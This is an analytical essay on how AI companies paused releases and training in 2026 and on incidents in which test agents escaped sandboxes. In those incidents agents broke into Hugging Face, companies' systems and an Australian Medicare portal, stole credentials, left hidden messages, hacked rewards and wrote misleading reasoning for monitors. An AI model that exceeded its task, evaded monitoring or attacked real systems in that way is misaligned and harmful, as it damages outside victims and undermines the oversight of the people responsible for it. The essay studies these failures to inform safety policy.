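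OpenAI also based a test on the Hugging Face incident. It gave models very hard tasks and a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 percent of tests and Astra never did. But in simulations that the UK's AI Security Institute ran and The Next Web described in September 2026, a pre-release version of Astra carried out an unrequested attack in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute had switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, so these rates don't apply to the product that customers use, but they do cast doubt on OpenAI's claim that Astra was its most aligned model so far.

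All of these tests compare Astra with an older model. To show what the hold achieved, OpenAI would have to publish the same measurements of Astra from the beginning and end of August.

On 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised safety concerns, KTVU reports. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had planned a public release in October and that the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its task in internal tests. With the first Astra, OpenAI could block dangerous requests and still sell the model for other uses. A tendency to exceed instructions is harder to isolate because it could appear in almost any job a customer gave the model.

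Rivals kept releasing models during both holds. Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, two days before Astra's rollout began, according to 9to5Mac. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* dates Anthropic's announcement of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 to 9 November, six weeks after OpenAI stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. As far as outsiders can tell, neither release led OpenAI to use its framework's clause about less careful rivals, and the clause may not have applied.

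### Training pauses after something went wrong

OpenAI had earlier given a few employees access to a model designed to work on one task for a long time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused access after the model failed in new ways that tests before deployment had missed. According to IT Brief UK, the model once tried to log in to other machines that its user was running and probed some that belonged to colleagues. Staff turned the failures into new tests, tightened the controls and restored limited access. Several weeks later, OpenAI had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

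This pause worked much like the waiting period Amodei would like, in which people watch a model in limited use before relying on it more heavily. It also shows a weakness in any rule that depends on a model passing its tests, since this model had passed.

The attack on Hugging Face in July led to a larger pause. OpenAI immediately paused its frontier models on research computers wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more restricted way of running code, then reviewed each kind of work separately. For two weeks, OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for customers. It held back its largest planned run until 28 August, and on 1 September it was still delaying some small experimental runs.

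OpenAI tested its older safeguards against the incident and concluded that the protections it was already using for customers would have prevented the attack. Its researchers had apparently been running powerful models with less protection than the public received. This can easily happen at a company that focuses on release decisions, because it adds its safeguards when the product is nearly finished.

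Anthropic also stopped some training. Fortune (2026) reports that it paused work on unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that came to light in late July, one of them during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. The two companies' pauses probably overlapped. In the two-company example from the competition models, a company loses much less by holding back when its rival does too, so each company may have paused when it had unusually little to lose, without arranging it with the other.

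OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The company resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after stopping, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

The evidence that the time reduced risk is stronger for this hold than for any other. OpenAI used teams of AI agents to attack its own research environment. The agents found unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's settings, which let them escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws it had found before it restarted training. It also reported that the agents had found no easy way to reach the internet undetected by its monitors. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely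 used data compression program, so the exercise helped other companies too.

Outsiders have not confirmed all of OpenAI's repairs. The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a trial review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of these to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they said they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

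OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October. A competitor that planned to stay paused until OpenAI resumed, and relied on the announcement, would have waited three weeks longer than necessary. Under a shared agreement, members would need to know immediately when any of them resumed training.

### Anthropic's announcement in November

Amodei's essay of 30 November describes four separate holds:

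- Anthropic moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models until its classifiers were better at detecting misuse.
- It limited employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.
- As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using a model that advances the frontier in research to improve later models.

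Press reports often failed to distinguish between holding back a release and holding back a training run. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, begins by saying that the company is pausing the release of its latest model. Nolan (2026) has a similar headline, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. But Anthropic had not yet started pre-training its next model, and the releases it paused were of other models it had already trained.

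Amodei wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", as Johnson quotes him. The passage doesn't name the models or give their planned release dates, so customers can't tell what they would have received without the pause. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* notes that the company had continued to release models in recent months, and it had announced Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 three weeks before the essay.

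Amodei said no incident or credible concern about one had prompted Anthropic's training delay. Over the previous months the company had moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and it was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models, according to Nolan. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* adds that the company has found and repaired more than 18,000 security problems and set up restricted computing environments for its most sensitive weights. It has also replaced some outside software with its own and is reviewing its training data. The number of repairs means little without knowing how serious the problems were. If the work isn't good enough by January, Anthropic will extend the delay.

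Lotz quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company is three months ahead, six weeks is half its lead. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that, weeks before the essay, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping with the work. At that pace, a company makes about as much progress in six weeks as it did in 12 weeks the year before.

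However, Anthropic will not lose all of that progress, because its smaller research projects are continuing. If its researchers use the six weeks to find a way to train the model with less computing power, the run may take less time, and the company would then lose less than six weeks.

The 14-day wait is a much smaller sacrifice: it would delay the laboratory by about a week in the earlier example of a model that doubles the speed of research. Business Today reports that security and alignment work is exempt once Anthropic has approved a model for internal use. The trial may be more useful for testing whether staff can separate safety research from other work. If they can't do this in their own company, a regulator imposing the 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes would have the same difficulty.

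Anthropic's policy probably did not require the training delay. The policy's promises to delay depend on what rivals are doing, and Amodei's remark that companies are a few months apart hardly suggests a significant lead. In June, Anthropic had argued that a pause by one laboratory would change who leads the field without producing the wider deliberation needed (Quartz, 2026). The delay is consistent with that argument if six weeks is too short to change who leads, but extending it to six months would be much harder to reconcile with the argument.

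### The holds side by side

In each of these cases, the company itself decided to hold back.

| Hold | What stopped | What prompted it | How long | Did the company's written policy require it? | Outside evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta: Muse | Release | Safety and security work, by Zuckerberg's account | About five months | Unclear | Staff reports of failures after launch |
| OpenAI: summer training pause | Reinforcement learning on models meant for customers | Attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks; largest run held until 28 August | Unclear | None on the pause itself |
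| Anthropic: summer training pause | Training of unreleased models | Two incidents | Several weeks | Probably not | None on the pause itself |
| OpenAI: Astra | Some internal work; release | Dangerous test results | Up to 27 days; cyber features limited for longer | Yes | UK institute tested a pre-release version |
| OpenAI: September pause | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | A model gained internet access | 11 days | Unclear | METR and Redwood had not verified earlier repairs |
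| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra | Release | Test results and researchers' concerns | No end date announced on 28 September | Unclear | Press reports of internal tests |
| Anthropic: next model | Pre-training | No incident, by Amodei's account | At least six weeks | Probably not | METR has staff inside the company |

Only the Astra hold was clearly tied to a written rule. In the other cases, executives used their own judgment and were sometimes more cautious than their policies required. This supports Zuckerberg's claim that companies don't need outside orders to hold back. But it also means a different chief executive, or the same one facing closer competition, could have decided otherwise without breaking any promise.

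### Tests stopped releases and accidents stopped training

Companies mostly held back releases because of what they knew about a model, while they mostly stopped training after something had gone wrong. OpenAI withheld Astra's cyber features because its tests showed what the model could do, and it halted GPT-6.1 Astra before customers could use it. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview well before the summer's incidents became public. The training pauses at both companies in the summer, and at OpenAI in September, each followed a failure of control.

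One reason is that managers have only forecasts to act on before or during training, and forecasts are easy to dispute until an accident supports them. Commercial timing may also matter, because a company about to launch a product already has to decide whether to go ahead, while an ordinary day of training requires no similar decision.

Anthropic's November delay is the exception, because no specific incident led the company to stop the pre-training run. But Amodei made the decision after a summer in which models from several companies, including his own, had broken into outside systems. The delay is therefore more fairly described as a response to earlier accidents than as a precaution taken before any had happened. Most industries learn this way, and it is still better than waiting for another accident.

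If the April date is right, the Muse delay began before Meta's August incident. The incident may still have lengthened the delay, and Meta has not said which work it finished before August and which it did afterwards.

If companies reliably catch dangerous products before launch, an agreement on releases would add little. An agreement or a law could add more at the training stage, where companies have usually acted too late to prevent the first accident.

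### An unsafe model or an unfinished product

Safety work is often hard to tell from ordinary product development, especially for agents. If Muse sent a customer's private messages to the wrong person, Meta would have both a safety problem and a product that customers wouldn't want. The same is true of GPT-6.1 Astra, since a business can't rely on a model that exceeds its instructions. Outsiders therefore can't learn much from either delay about what the company would do if safety and profit conflicted.

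Astra's cyber features are a better test. Many customers would have paid for them, but OpenAI restricted them because they worked extremely well. The same reasoning applies to Mythos Preview. In both cases, a company withheld something valuable because criminals might use it to harm other people. Doing so had some commercial benefit, since a large attack would have brought lawsuits and bad publicity, but each company gave up immediate sales.

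Anthropic had both safety and commercial reasons to delay training. Protecting the weights keeps a dangerous model from criminals and stops rivals from copying an expensive asset. Better alignment makes the model safer and easier to sell. The company also had a reputation to repair. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers had recently broken with it, that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that it was not a safe laboratory, and that more than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. None of this makes the delay insincere, and a policy that relies on self-restraint works best when a company has several good reasons to follow it.

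A company would find it harder to hold back a model that works well, sells well and launches without upsetting customers, but makes a disaster slightly more likely. There is no confirmed example on record of a company giving up such a model altogether.

### What holding back cost

No company has published a figure for the cost of holding back a release or training run. OpenAI wrote in August that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and that a significant number of projects were still waiting to move to safer systems. Amodei wrote in November of "costly delays" to releases and internal use.

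MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%* relays an analyst's estimate that Anthropic's annualised revenue was $81 billion at the end of October, which is about $9.3 billion for six weeks. Anthropic would not lose all of this if a new model were six weeks late, because customers would keep using its existing models. As a rough calculation, if the new model would have raised sales by 10 percent (an invented figure), the delay would cost about $930 million. The loss would be larger if customers left for a competitor and stayed there, and smaller if the training run later caught up.

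Safeguards and delays also burden users. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including the defense of computer systems. If defenders wait a month for a tool that could find flaws in a hospital's software, criminals have another month to find them. OpenAI tried to reduce this problem by giving security professionals access to the advanced features before the general public.

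Some commentators have treated Anthropic's share price as evidence that restraint costs nothing. The shares opened about 7 percent higher on 30 November and closed at $106.45, a rise of 15.9 percent. This makes it hard to argue that investors punished the company for its announcement, but several other things could have moved the price:

- MSCI, a company that compiles stock market indexes, was about to add Anthropic on 1 December, so funds that track its indexes had to buy the shares. EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026) reports that they had already gained about 11 percent on Friday and were up more than 3 percent before trading opened on Monday.
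- Technology shares rose in general, with the Nasdaq Composite index gaining 1.45 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026).
- Over the weekend people in the industry had passed on rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. Anthropic has not confirmed them, and some experts think that they were probably exaggerated.

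MarketBeat's report lists the expected purchases by index funds and the revenue forecast as good news for the shares, and the training delay as bad news. Software wrote the report, so it is not evidence of what investors thought. But the good news it lists may explain why the shares rose on the day the company announced the delay. They might have gained even more without the delay.

The share price was also volatile. *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026), a German market report, records a low of $73.85 on 25 November and a close of $121.04 on 3 December, the day Nasdaq announced that Anthropic would join another important index. The shares rose 24 percent between that low and the close on 27 November, before Amodei published his essay. A 16 percent gain was therefore not unusual enough for this company to need a special explanation.

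At most, the episode shows that a newly listed company could announce a six-week delay without an obvious collapse in its value. Investors might react differently to a year-long delay, or to one that let a competitor take many of Anthropic's customers. Amodei has warned that the company may extend the delay in January, which could provide a cleaner test of how investors react, especially if no index fund has to buy shares that week.

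### Approvals that leave no record

Most of what the public knows about these holds comes from the companies themselves. A company has good reason to announce a delay that makes its managers look responsible, but little reason to announce that a model barely passed its tests or that an executive approved it despite objections. Outsiders may never hear of such a decision unless something goes wrong, and even then they may hear about the accident but not the warning that came before it.

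Testers from the UK's AI Security Institute took six hours to find a universal jailbreak in OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a method of getting around the model's safeguards for many different requests. OpenAI said it had addressed the issue, and that its outside testers had confirmed the final version blocked all the serious cyber jailbreaks they had verified. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that the institute couldn't properly test that final version, and concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word. The release may have been safe, but the public knows about the doubt only because an outside institute had examined an earlier version.

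Nobody can calculate how often self-restraint works from the list of holds alone, because it omits the unsafe models that companies approved. Suppose that companies held back eight unsafe models in a year. The list would be the same whether they had caught eight of ten unsafe models or eight of forty.

Companies may also have held back models without announcing it. A company might cancel a dangerous model early and keep quiet because an announcement would reveal to competitors what it had been trying to build. Counting public announcements would then give such companies less credit than they deserve and favour those that advertise their caution.

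METR's staff at Anthropic could record decisions about releases and training runs as they happen. Comparing companies would require evaluators at each one to list every model that reached a release decision, including those that managers approved, with its test results, any staff objections and the date testing ended. They could publish the totals without naming unreleased products, so readers would know how many models were launched for each one held back.

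## Commitments missed, and harm that came before release

Outsiders can spot a missing safety report more easily than a doubtful approval, because anyone can check for a report on launch day. In 2025 several companies released models before publishing the safety reports outsiders expected. In 2026, models still in testing or training broke into the computers of outside organisations. Critics of company controls cite both the late reports and the break-ins, although the two problems need different remedies.

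### Launches without the promised paperwork

Under the White House commitments, companies promised to publish reports on significant new models, including the results of safety tests. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without one, saying that this version was experimental and that the documentation would follow. About three weeks later it published a short document, in which critics found little about dangerous abilities. That August, 60 British parliamentarians also accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises, which Google denied.

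OpenAI gave subscribers deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, on 2 February 2025, but did not publish the system card until 25 February. In April it released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. It published some test results online the following month. Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends on which models count as significant, and OpenAI made that judgement itself.

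xAI missed a date that it had set. It published a draft safety framework in February 2025 and promised a final version within three months, but took until 20 August. It had meanwhile launched Grok 4 on 9 July without a safety report, which it also published on 20 August, six weeks late. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said at the time of the launch that the company had tested the model for dangerous abilities. Until August, outsiders had to take his word for it.

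Most of these companies eventually published something, and nobody has linked the gaps to a particular harm. But a safety report is most useful before people start to rely on the model, when a critic who finds a weak test might still change the launch.

Testing periods also became shorter. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to examine models, down from months. A GPT-4 tester told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities were found only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient and that it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation saves time on existing tests, but it helps much less with finding dangers that nobody has thought to look for.

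In the first well-known dispute of 2026, The Midas Project accused OpenAI in February of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model treated as High for cybersecurity, without protections against misalignment that OpenAI's own framework required. If that was true, OpenAI had also broken California's SB 53. OpenAI said it had complied. It argued that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the protections applied only when a model also had a high degree of autonomy.

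A shared slowdown would fix these problems only if it also set deadlines. A rule requiring companies to publish a model's report before launching it would fix the late reports, and a company that finishes its tests before launch would lose very little.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The July attack on Hugging Face happened during a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran two models as agents in an isolated environment and switched off some safeguards so that the scores would reflect the models' full abilities. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), agents reached the public internet on 8 July and searched for the answers to the test. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran their own code on 41 of the servers behind Hugging Face's live service, took full control of at least one machine, and downloaded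 four private code repositories.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, a security tool alerted OpenAI to strange activity in its network. On 20 July, its staff found that credentials the agents had collected matched those Hugging Face had reported stolen. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on 21 July.

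OpenAI was therefore quick to disclose the attack, but slow to notice the behaviour that led to it:

- In May, agents in training began leaving one another messages on an internal server. By 26 May some had used it to reach the internet, and around that time an internal team saw both the messages and the forbidden access.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.
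- On 5 July, after the server had failed, staff found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, blocked the known weaknesses, and restarted cyber evaluations on 7 July.
- On 8 July agents were back on the internet.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. It also says that its incident response leaders did not understand the message board's importance when they dealt with the server in early July.

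An independent account exists, but Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only 7 to 13 July. The May observation and the June decision fall outside those dates, so the public knows about them mainly from OpenAI, which to its credit published details that make it look careless.

The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so the company never had to decide whether to release it.

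### Break-ins during tests by Irregular

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 past test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic began the search on 23 July and by the next day had found six runs in which Claude had broken into real systems, about one in 23,500. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that these runs affected three organisations and that the earliest dated from April.

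Irregular, a security firm that tests AI models, had helped run these exercises. In each one, Claude had to break into a fictional network and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic wrote in its instructions that there was no internet access, but there was, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

The three models involved behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. It wrote in its reasoning that the company was real, but carried on. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that was public for about an hour and ran on 15 systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials taken from that system to go further into the company's infrastructure. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke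 into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July. It had reached two of them by then, and neither had noticed the intrusion. It later reported a fourth incident, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), so the July announcement was incomplete.

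Meta's case also arose from a test with Irregular. Mann reported in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that Muse Spark 1.1 had breached a company and changed its internal systems. Meta confirmed the incident after that story appeared, according to Fortune (2026). Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) shows that Meta acknowledged the breach on 5 August, which press lists often give as the date of the breach itself. Meta said in its defence that the model had not escaped a secure environment or carried out an advanced attack.

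Google took longest to tell the public after learning of its case. In May, Gemini guessed a password to enter one company's service and used login details it had found online to enter two others. Irregular says that in late July it told the developers affected by the fault, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*. Google confirmed the break-ins on 18 September, after an inquiry from The Wall Street Journal. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google had considered public disclosure unnecessary because it thought the safety checks had worked. Google said it had made sure the companies knew and that Gemini stopped in all three cases. But Gemini stopped only after entering their systems, so the checks limited the damage but did not prevent the break-ins.

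These cases complicate the view, shared by Amodei and Zuckerberg, that outside evaluators make AI safer. Irregular was an outside evaluator, and the faulty test environments gave several companies' models a route to real systems. Unless someone also inspects the evaluators, more testing by more organisations creates more places from which a model can reach real systems.

### The Medicare portal

The longest delay in telling a victim involved an Australian government website. On 18 June (19 June in Australia) OpenAI gave an internal agent a research question about public spending on medicine. The agent lacked the usual safeguards. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, it failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance system. It read internal files and created a small test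 file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records.

OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a retrospective review of billions of runs. It told Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, by email on 10 September. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts 84 days from the breach to the email. OpenAI apparently didn't know what its agent had done for about the first 55 of those days, but it knew for at least the last 29.

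The email went to a public mailbox for tip-offs, which staff checked once a day. They saw it on 11 September, took the portal offline on the 15th, and informed the prime minister's office on the 19th, so the government also lost some time.

ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* quotes OpenAI's explanation that it had been "validating and investigating the facts". Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. He said the response "was not good enough" and that OpenAI had learned to notify people even when it had only partial information. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

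By then OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving misaligned agents. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the company was spending over $500,000 a day on its review of old runs, which it had extended back to November 2025. OpenAI was evidently investigating seriously, but it had run these agents for months without a reliable way to know which websites they had entered.

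### How long disclosure took

| Case | Date of breach | How it came to light | Notice to those affected | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face detected it; OpenAI later found the link | 20 July | 21 July (Hugging Face on 16 July) |
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | Anthropic's review of old tests | 27 July | 30 July |
| Meta: one company | Not published | Press report | Not published | 5 August |
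| Google: three companies | May | Irregular told developers in late July | Date not published | 18 September, after a press inquiry |
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI's review of old runs | 10 September | Late September, by the Australian prime minister |

Anthropic took three days to contact its victims after identifying the break-ins, and OpenAI took at least 29 days to contact Services Australia. Kwon's concern about incomplete facts could justify a delay in telling the public, but it is a much weaker reason not to tell a website's owner about a security flaw. Anyone else who found the flaw in the meantime could have exploited it.

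Journalists forced some of the disclosures. Meta and Google confirmed their cases after press reports or questions. After Reuters wrote about a German wiki site that OpenAI's agents had taken over, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had been using wiki sites as message boards, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). If companies are supposed to examine their own systems after a rival's accident, as Anthropic did, a company that keeps quiet deprives the others of the warning.

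The law did little to speed up disclosure. SB 53 makes companies report certain serious incidents to California, but Fortune (2026) found no American law that required OpenAI to disclose incidents like the one on the German wiki. The European Union's AI Act gives developers of the riskiest general-purpose models 15 days to report a serious incident to its AI Office, and two days for the most serious. If a 15-day limit for the Medicare breach had started on 12 August, OpenAI would have had to give notice two weeks before it sent the email. The European rule may not cover the unreleased model that did most of the work in July, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

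According to Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026), on 16 September OpenAI published its own schedule for reporting misalignment, along with six incidents. Cases ready for disclosure are to appear within six business days, and those that need a little investigation within 12. But Tom's Hardware points out that incidents affecting a third party go on a "Slow Track" for security reasons, with an initial notice as soon as possible. The public may therefore wait longest to learn about incidents that hurt somebody outside the company, though it makes sense to give victims time to repair their systems before disclosure.

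Far more cases may follow. Mills (2026), in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, reported on 26 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were examining tens of thousands of incidents. These include attempts to get around safeguards or avoid monitoring, and most are not known to have caused harm, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Probe Tens Of Thousands Of AI Model Security Incidents*. The numbers are large partly because companies test on a large scale. If one run in a million goes wrong, a company that carries out a billion runs will have a thousand incidents. Even a low failure rate is therefore a concern when a single run can reach someone else's computer.

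### Which controls could have prevented the break-ins

Holding back a product would not have prevented any of these break-ins. In several cases the harm came from the tests companies run to make release decisions, so a more careful release policy could have increased the risk by requiring more tests.

A pause on training might not have prevented all of these incidents. A halt to training models above some level, like the one requested in the 2023 letter, would have prevented the Hugging Face attack only if it had started before OpenAI trained its research prototype. Companies could still have tested the models they already had. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three Anthropic models involved, was the one that knowingly continued attacking a real company. The waiting period that Amodei wants would not have helped much either, because he would exempt safety testing.

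A stop triggered by a loss of containment fits the evidence better. OpenAI's staff saw agents on the internet in late May, about six weeks before the July attack. A rule requiring the company to stop running those agents until it could explain and block their access would probably have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July, after the damage. It could have adopted such a rule without any competitor's agreement.

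OpenAI says that on-call staff decided to let the test continue in June, and that senior people didn't yet know what the message board meant. That looks more like poor communication than commercial pressure. An agreement with rivals would have helped only if it had specified who must stop a test and when.

### The case that these were operational faults

If a wrong setting or an overlooked alarm caused each incident, each company can fix its own systems and Zuckerberg's position still holds. Anthropic makes a version of this argument about its own cases, which it considers closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure because its models had instructions to attack and false information about where they were. It thinks some of the fixes may be simple, such as telling the model clearly which systems are in scope. Irregular said in September that it had fixed the known problems on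 its side weeks earlier.

OpenAI also has evidence that ordinary precautions work. When it repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and software used in the public ChatGPT, the models' tendency to compromise the systems around them could fall more than a hundredfold. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour it found.

Before the attack, on 5 and 6 July, OpenAI's engineers fixed the weaknesses they knew about, but within two days of the last repair, agents had found another way out. Correcting a wrong setting doesn't stop a capable model from looking for the next weakness. OpenAI's September pause, after another configuration error let a research model reach the internet, suggests that even a large overhaul leaves some weaknesses in place.

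Training had also contributed to the breach. OpenAI found that in some runs it had rewarded agents for reaching an answer by exploiting their surroundings, which can teach a model to do it again. CyberScoop reports that the company concluded the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security. Better network controls would contain such a model without removing what it had learned.

Anthropic's most hopeful observation is that its newest model stopped on its own, though only after scanning thousands of targets and breaking into one. Anthropic rightly cautions that these were isolated incidents and not a controlled comparison. The Free Press Journal reports that some OpenAI staff see the Hugging Face incident as a one-off, while other executives and researchers doubt that they can prevent all such behaviour.

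The operational reading is strong for the Irregular cases and weaker for Hugging Face. Even where it holds, a company that can fix a fault may not have enough reason to look for it. Anthropic's break-ins went unnoticed for up to three months, until a competitor's embarrassment prompted a search that found them within two days. The victims had no say in how carefully anyone set up the tests. A common minimum standard for containing models, with a short deadline for telling those affected, would address this directly. It could be a law or an agreement, and it would require only companies whose containment fell short to slow down.

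### Models that staff think may never be safe to release

Companies normally treat a hold on a model's release as temporary, but in late November some employees of Anthropic and OpenAI questioned that assumption. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They said both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

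The sources gave two main technical reasons. Models that learn by trial and error get better at cheating to win rewards as they become more capable, which happened in ExploitGym. The most advanced internal models have also sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version for the people monitoring them. If this is right, extra months of testing may add less confidence than they used to, because a model could behave well only during the test.

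OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and pointed to its delayed pre-training. The spokesperson added, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

The sources are anonymous, and the account includes no test results that outsiders could examine. Two dozen people are too few to show how common their view is in companies with thousands of staff, though their number makes it hard to dismiss as one person's grievance. Some also feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety. Six days later, Amodei said Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models, which is some evidence against that fear, at least for now.

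One option under discussion is to keep the most capable models inside the companies and sell only restricted products built on them, for example in science and mathematics. This would keep dangerous models from the public, as release controls are meant to do, but researchers warn that internal testing and use carry risks of their own, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. The option would also concentrate power in the way Zuckerberg and Altman both fear.

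## Pauses and self-regulation in other fields

The frontier AI companies have never paused together, and their oldest safety framework dates from 2023, so their record is too short to show whether a shared slowdown or each company's own controls would last. Other fields have longer records. Groups of biologists have paused work together, and so have nuclear powers. American chemical manufacturers and nuclear power companies each tried to regulate themselves after a disaster, with very different results.

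### The pause on gene splicing

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. Nobody knew whether the altered microbes could spread disease. Many of the researchers were biochemists, who had less experience than microbiologists in handling dangerous organisms, according to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*. In April 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences convened a panel led by Paul Berg, a molecular biologist at Stanford. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* traces the panel's alarm to a recent experiment in which a researcher named Morrow copied an animal gene in bacteria. If that worked, someone could probably do the same with genes for toxins or cancer.

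That summer Berg's group published a letter in Science and Nature asking colleagues everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. *Trust in Science* describes these as making self-copying DNA that carried genes for antibiotic resistance or bacterial toxins, and combining self-copying DNA with DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses. Other genetic research continued.

Berg's group had to trust scientists to comply, because it had no inspectors and no way to punish anyone who went ahead. But the field was small, and a scientist who ran a forbidden experiment would have gained little credit without publishing the result.

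The pause lasted until February 1975, when about 140 people, most of them biologists, met for four days at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They voted to replace it with guidelines under which riskier experiments needed stronger containment. In the Los Angeles Times' *DNA scientists once halted their own apocalyptic research* (2023), a journalist who attended recalls an unspoken fear that Congress would impose much heavier rules if the scientists didn't write their own. The National Institutes of Health, which funds much of American biomedical research, then turned the guidelines into rules and enforced them.

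A year later, when Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for this research in Cambridge, Massachusetts, the city appointed a review board of residents, including a nurse, a nun and an engineer. The board heard evidence for months and settled on safeguards much like those of the scientists. Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026) recommends the board as a model for AI and credits its clear rules with drawing the biotechnology industry to Cambridge. The presence of Harvard and MIT must have helped too, but the rules evidently didn't drive companies away.

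### The nuclear test moratorium

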